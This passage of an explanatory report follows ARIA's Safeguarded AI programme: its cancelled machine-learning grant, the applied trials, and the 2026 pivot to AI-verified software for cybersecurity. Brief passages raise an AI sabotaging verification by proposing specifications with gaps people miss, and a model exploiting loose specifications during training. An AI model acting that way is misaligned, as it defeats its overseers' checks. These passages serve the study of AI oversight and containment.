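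### The machine learning organisation that ARIA never chose

The machine learning area (TA2) was to receive the programme's largest grant, £18m, or about 30% of the budget. In April 2025 ARIA offered £1m in total to up to five teams, each with one or two full-time people, to spend 3.5 months preparing proposals. It funded a handful of teams and then opened the competition for the £18m to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October.

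The winner had to be a non-profit with very strong security. Dalrymple wanted it to adapt an existing advanced AI model for four tasks: helping experts write world models, reasoning consistently about them, verifying that plans were safe, and training controllers with a safe backup. ARIA reserved the right not to choose a winner.

ARIA had also relaxed what counted as verification. A revised version of the thesis accepted probability estimates that become correct only as computation grows without limit. This allowed methods like Bengio's, but such an estimate may be wrong by an unknown amount when the AI has to act.

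The call was meant to compare the new controllers with ordinary AI agents and so disprove the objection that provably safe AI would be uncompetitive. When ARIA cancelled the £18m grant, the programme lost its most direct test of that objection.

### Trial applications

The nine applications teams (TA3) had to find out what customers needed and prepare to try the gatekeeper on real problems. Two are at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes SAGEflex, which aims to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to help balance the power grid. Network operators have avoided the kind of AI SAGEflex uses because it lacks safety guarantees. The team is therefore writing safety specifications, a series of test problems and software to compare solutions. Oxford's other project verifies AI that manages business processes.

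The University of York received £460,000 to study automated driving, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*. Mind Foundry, an AI company, worked with the engineering firm WSP on maintaining ageing bridges and other structures.

SAILS, which HASH runs alongside UHURA, studies supply chains for medicines. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes more than 100 interviews the team held in 2025 with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. The team also built a library of supply-chain processes, turned them into mathematical models with Oxford and other ARIA-funded teams, and generated artificial data for testing. Many of the models are Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places to show, for example, a batch passing from the factory to quality control.

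HASH proposed six uses, including one for medicines that must stay between 2 and 8°C. The AI would predict when a shipment was about to get too warm and then reroute or pause it. The world model would cover the weather along the route, alternative routes, how quickly the medicine spoils and whether replacement stock exists. The specification would forbid the AI from recommending anything that makes overheating more likely or from delivering medicine that has failed an assessment or still needs one.

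Read literally, the rule about overheating would stop the AI from choosing a faster but slightly warmer route to a hospital that is about to run out. HASH also wants the system to "always correctly detect" temperature problems, which no proof can guarantee if a sensor breaks. A workable specification would have to include how often sensors may fail and how to weigh a spoiled shipment against a late one.

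The interviews suggest that companies are not ready for a gatekeeper anyway. Much of the knowledge it would need is in the heads of experienced planners, and suppliers are often unwilling or unable to share data. Most of those who discussed automation wanted to approve or change the AI's decisions themselves. Some staff repeat an AI's analysis by hand because they cannot see how it reached its answer, a problem that a certificate might help with. HASH sells software for this market, so it has an interest in finding demand, but its reporting of these obstacles makes its account more believable.

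HASH planned pilots with multinational companies for 2026, and by June its founders said pilots were already running. Its route to full automation starts with joining up company data and monitoring shipments, and the AI acts by itself only at the last stage. The early stages would be useful without any proof, so a pilot could succeed without testing whether the safety guarantee works.

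## The change of course, November 2025 to December 2026: from gatekeepers to verified software

In autumn 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the £18m machine learning grant. By May 2026 ARIA had also changed the programme's purpose from trying to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers to using AI to prove that important software is secure.

| | 2024 plan | Plan since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | A society that is harder to attack |
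| Source of the AI | A new non-profit with an £18m grant | Models that AI companies already sell |
| Purpose of the tools (TA1) | Proving that AI controllers of physical systems are safe | The same, plus software, computer chips and scientific models |
| First applications | Power grids, supply chains, medical trials | Cybersecurity |

### Why ARIA cancelled the £18m grant

Dalrymple gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, showed the same trend. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the programme needed, which made a separate team much less valuable.

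Shortly before the deadline for applications, he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of them. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed that they should. ARIA moved the £18m to the tools area (TA1).

Dalrymple's reasoning is strong for writing code and finding proofs, which AI companies want their models to do anyway. But ARIA had also wanted the grant's winner to set new standards for governance and security in AI development. His reasoning is weaker there, because faster progress at AI companies doesn't provide those standards.

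### Why it dropped the physical applications

In early 2026 ARIA cancelled the second phase of the original applications area (TA3), which would have funded more work on physical systems. The existing teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few of them.

According to ARIA's programme page, the trials were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI to customers than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA now considered this false, which meant that people could choose a dangerous model without a gatekeeper.

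Later events mostly support ARIA's change of course. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, but in June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. Companies may delay a release, but ARIA's original plan needed restrictions that lasted for years.

The second version of the programme thesis, published in May 2026, gave another reason: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. None of these reasons concerns the gatekeeper's technical design, which ARIA never tested in full. The new thesis keeps the combined main controller, monitor and backup as a possible later application. But the programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA has not decided whether to hold another funding call for applications that year.

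### A new director

Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, and became its technical advisor. In *Term-limited by design* (2026), ARIA described the handover as a normal part of its model. Directors usually serve three years and can stay for two more.

Ammann had co-founded the research organisation PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, and led it since 2021. She left to become the programme's technical specialist under Dalrymple, who had encouraged her to apply, as she explained on the forum LessWrong. She also took part in the conversation that led to the first cancellation, so as the new director she continued a change she had helped to start.

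ARIA's programme page still listed Ammann as programme director in mid-October 2026. In early December neither that page nor ARIA's *Our team* page listed a director for Safeguarded AI, and ARIA appears not to have announced who leads it now.

### A store that accepts only checked work

ARIA now expects AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to be the main users of its tools. In the new thesis, Ammann compared the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most business databases. She wanted an equivalent for uncertain knowledge that people or AI assemble from many parts.

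The main piece of software is a store for programs, models, specifications and proofs. Programmers usually keep these as text files and run a proof checker on them separately. ARIA's store would do both jobs and could reject any claim submitted without a valid proof, so every theorem in it would be true as long as the checker and its basic assumptions were sound.

Suppose one agent speeds up a function that looks up customers' accounts, and the new version sometimes returns nothing. Meanwhile, a second agent writes a payment program whose proof relies on the function always returning an account. The agents have edited different files, so ordinary version control would combine their work without warning. The store would reject the combination and identify the broken assumption. It would recheck only the proofs that depend on the change, which would save a lot of time when thousands of agents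 are working at once.

Each agent would have its own copy of the store, so it could work without waiting for the others. The store would also record failed attempts and counterexamples to proposed certificates, so that later agents could learn from them.

This leaves people to check the specifications and assumptions. ARIA wants a small human team to be able to steer and audit a much larger group of agents, using software that flags hidden assumptions and unusual cases. This may be the hardest part, because agents can write specifications much faster than people can read them.

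The plan also depends on how well AI companies can make their models follow people's intentions. Ammann left open whether current methods will keep working as models improve, and whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. An AI could sabotage the work by suggesting a specification with a gap that people would miss.

Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use the tools to train new models. Because a proof has to cover every case, a model could not succeed by handling only the tested cases, as it sometimes can with ordinary tests. But it could still learn to exploit loose specifications. ARIA would also be helping companies to build more capable AI, even though the programme began by trying to restrict how AI was used.

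### Why start with cybersecurity?

AI is making it easier to attack software. In its call for proposals of 20 May 2026, ARIA noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Ammann thinks defenders should use the same models to find and fix flaws. But they also have to install each fix, often in old systems that must keep running, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, as she argued in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

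For example, suppose a server sends each message back to its sender, and relies on a two-byte number in the message to tell how long the message is. An attacker sends 10 bytes but gives the length as 60,000. The server then returns those 10 bytes plus the next 59,990 bytes in its memory, which might include passwords. Testers may never try a false length, but a proof that the server never reads past the end of a message covers all 65,536 possible values.

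Focusing on software also avoids much of the strongest objection to the 2024 plan. Engineers have to estimate how water or living cells will behave, but the rules of a well-defined programming language define exactly what each instruction does, so they can replace most of the world model.

The description becomes less exact closer to the hardware. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can introduce a flaw even if the source code is correct. Chip designers often describe those instructions only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. Attackers can target any layer below the one the proof covers, so ARIA wants to extend proofs downwards over time.

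Incomplete specifications remain a problem. If the engineers had specified only that the server never *writes* past the end of a message, they could have proved that it met the specification, and it could still have leaked the passwords.

Many attacks also fall outside the model. ARIA excluded those that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with software before delivery or measure a device's physical behaviour. It estimated that the remaining attacks, which it calls "pure cyber", cause 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave more than half of that cost. ARIA valued a robust solution at £1 trillion a year or more, but reaching that figure would require replacing a huge amount of software worldwide.

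One of ARIA's suggested projects is to verify the software that decides which devices may connect through WireGuard, which creates encrypted links between devices. The proof would have to hold as people add devices, replace keys and withdraw access, but it would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the network's owner issues identities correctly. If an attacker tricked the owner into issuing an identity, the verified software would let the attacker connect without violating its specification.

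### Can AI make proofs cheap enough?

The main precedent is HACMS, the DARPA programme that Fisher created before she joined ARIA. Between 2012 and 2017 its teams built verified flight-control software for vehicles including a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. One verified component was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart.

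HACMS showed that proofs can protect real machines, but the amount of work involved was a serious obstacle. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, because proofs have tended to become disproportionately harder as systems grow. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

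ARIA cited a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues as evidence that AI can reduce this cost. Language models with no special preparation had to write a program for each of 12,504 formal specifications and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny automates much of each proof, which probably explains part of the difference.

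Models have improved a great deal since then, so these percentages probably understate what AI can now do. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so it didn't test how well AI can write them.

A more realistic example came in early 2026 from the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Its team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, and then proved that compressing and decompressing a file always returns the original data. This is impressive for AI with no special training in proofs.

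Still, the theorem alone is a weak security specification. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that the library compressed, but an attacker would probably send a malformed file designed to confuse the decompressor. Engineers would need a separate proof for that case.

### The funding call and the eight projects

ARIA offered £20m for three to six teams to build verified software and one independent team to attack it. Each building team would receive about £2.5m to £3.5m, mainly to pay for two to four people and computing. ARIA expected computing to cost up to £200,000 per eight-week cycle, or up to £1.4m over seven cycles, which is close to half of a typical team's budget.

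Each cycle has three stages:

1. For six weeks, the teams build a component and prove that it meets a stated specification. They also have to state what they assume an attacker can do.
2. For one week, the attacking team tries to break every component and documents its attempts. It can watch the builders' work from the start, so it has time to prepare.
3. For one week, the builders study the results and agree on the next target with ARIA.

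Short cycles make sense when AI's abilities change within months. A team could first verify the part of a remote-login server that reads incoming messages, then the login process, and eventually replace the whole server.

The attacks could find gaps in the specifications. However, a week is a short time to attack several systems, and ARIA originally expected the attackers to handle three to five at a time. If they find nothing, that will be weaker evidence of security than the sustained attacks in HACMS provided.

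Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs so outsiders can inspect them. If a team takes no steps towards using or selling its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. These terms partly make up for ARIA's lack of a guaranteed customer.

ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22m, more than a third of the programme's budget. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The work on agents is probably the closest to the original plan. A verified barrier could limit which files and networks an AI can reach, without anyone having to predict how the AI's actions would affect the outside world.

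ARIA appears not to have published any results from the projects. If the teams started on 1 September, as ARIA planned, they would have finished their first cycle in late October and still been in their second in early December.

The call is still open to more building teams. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October 2026 as the next deadline. According to its funding page, ARIA reviews proposals every quarter and may decide not to fund any.

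### Does the work still need public money?

Other organisations now use AI to verify software without ARIA's help. Besides the Lean FRO's work on zlib, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries in October 2026. This supports Dalrymple's decision not to pay for a separate AI, since general-purpose models became useful for proofs without one. It also weakens the case for the rest of the programme, because companies may do much of the same work anyway.

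The doubt is most serious for the tools, because Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the £18m grant also applies to the work that received the money. A company whose AI can write verified software can use that AI to build a store for its own agents, and Lean has an established community.

ARIA's strongest argument is that companies have little reason to build an open system that also handles power grids, uncertain probabilities and scientific models. But many of those uses are further away now that the programme has put cybersecurity first. ARIA would also have to show that agents work better with its store than with existing tools, and it appears not to have published such a comparison.

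Public money seems easier to justify for the cybersecurity projects. An AI company can advertise its model by proving theorems about popular libraries, but it gains much less from helping a water company replace its remote-access software. Someone has to learn from the operator what the software must do, pay outsiders to attack it, and fit it into old equipment that cannot be switched off for long. ARIA is paying for independent attacks and offers teams contacts with infrastructure operators. An operator installing one of the components and continuing to use it would be better evidence for the programme than many new proofs.
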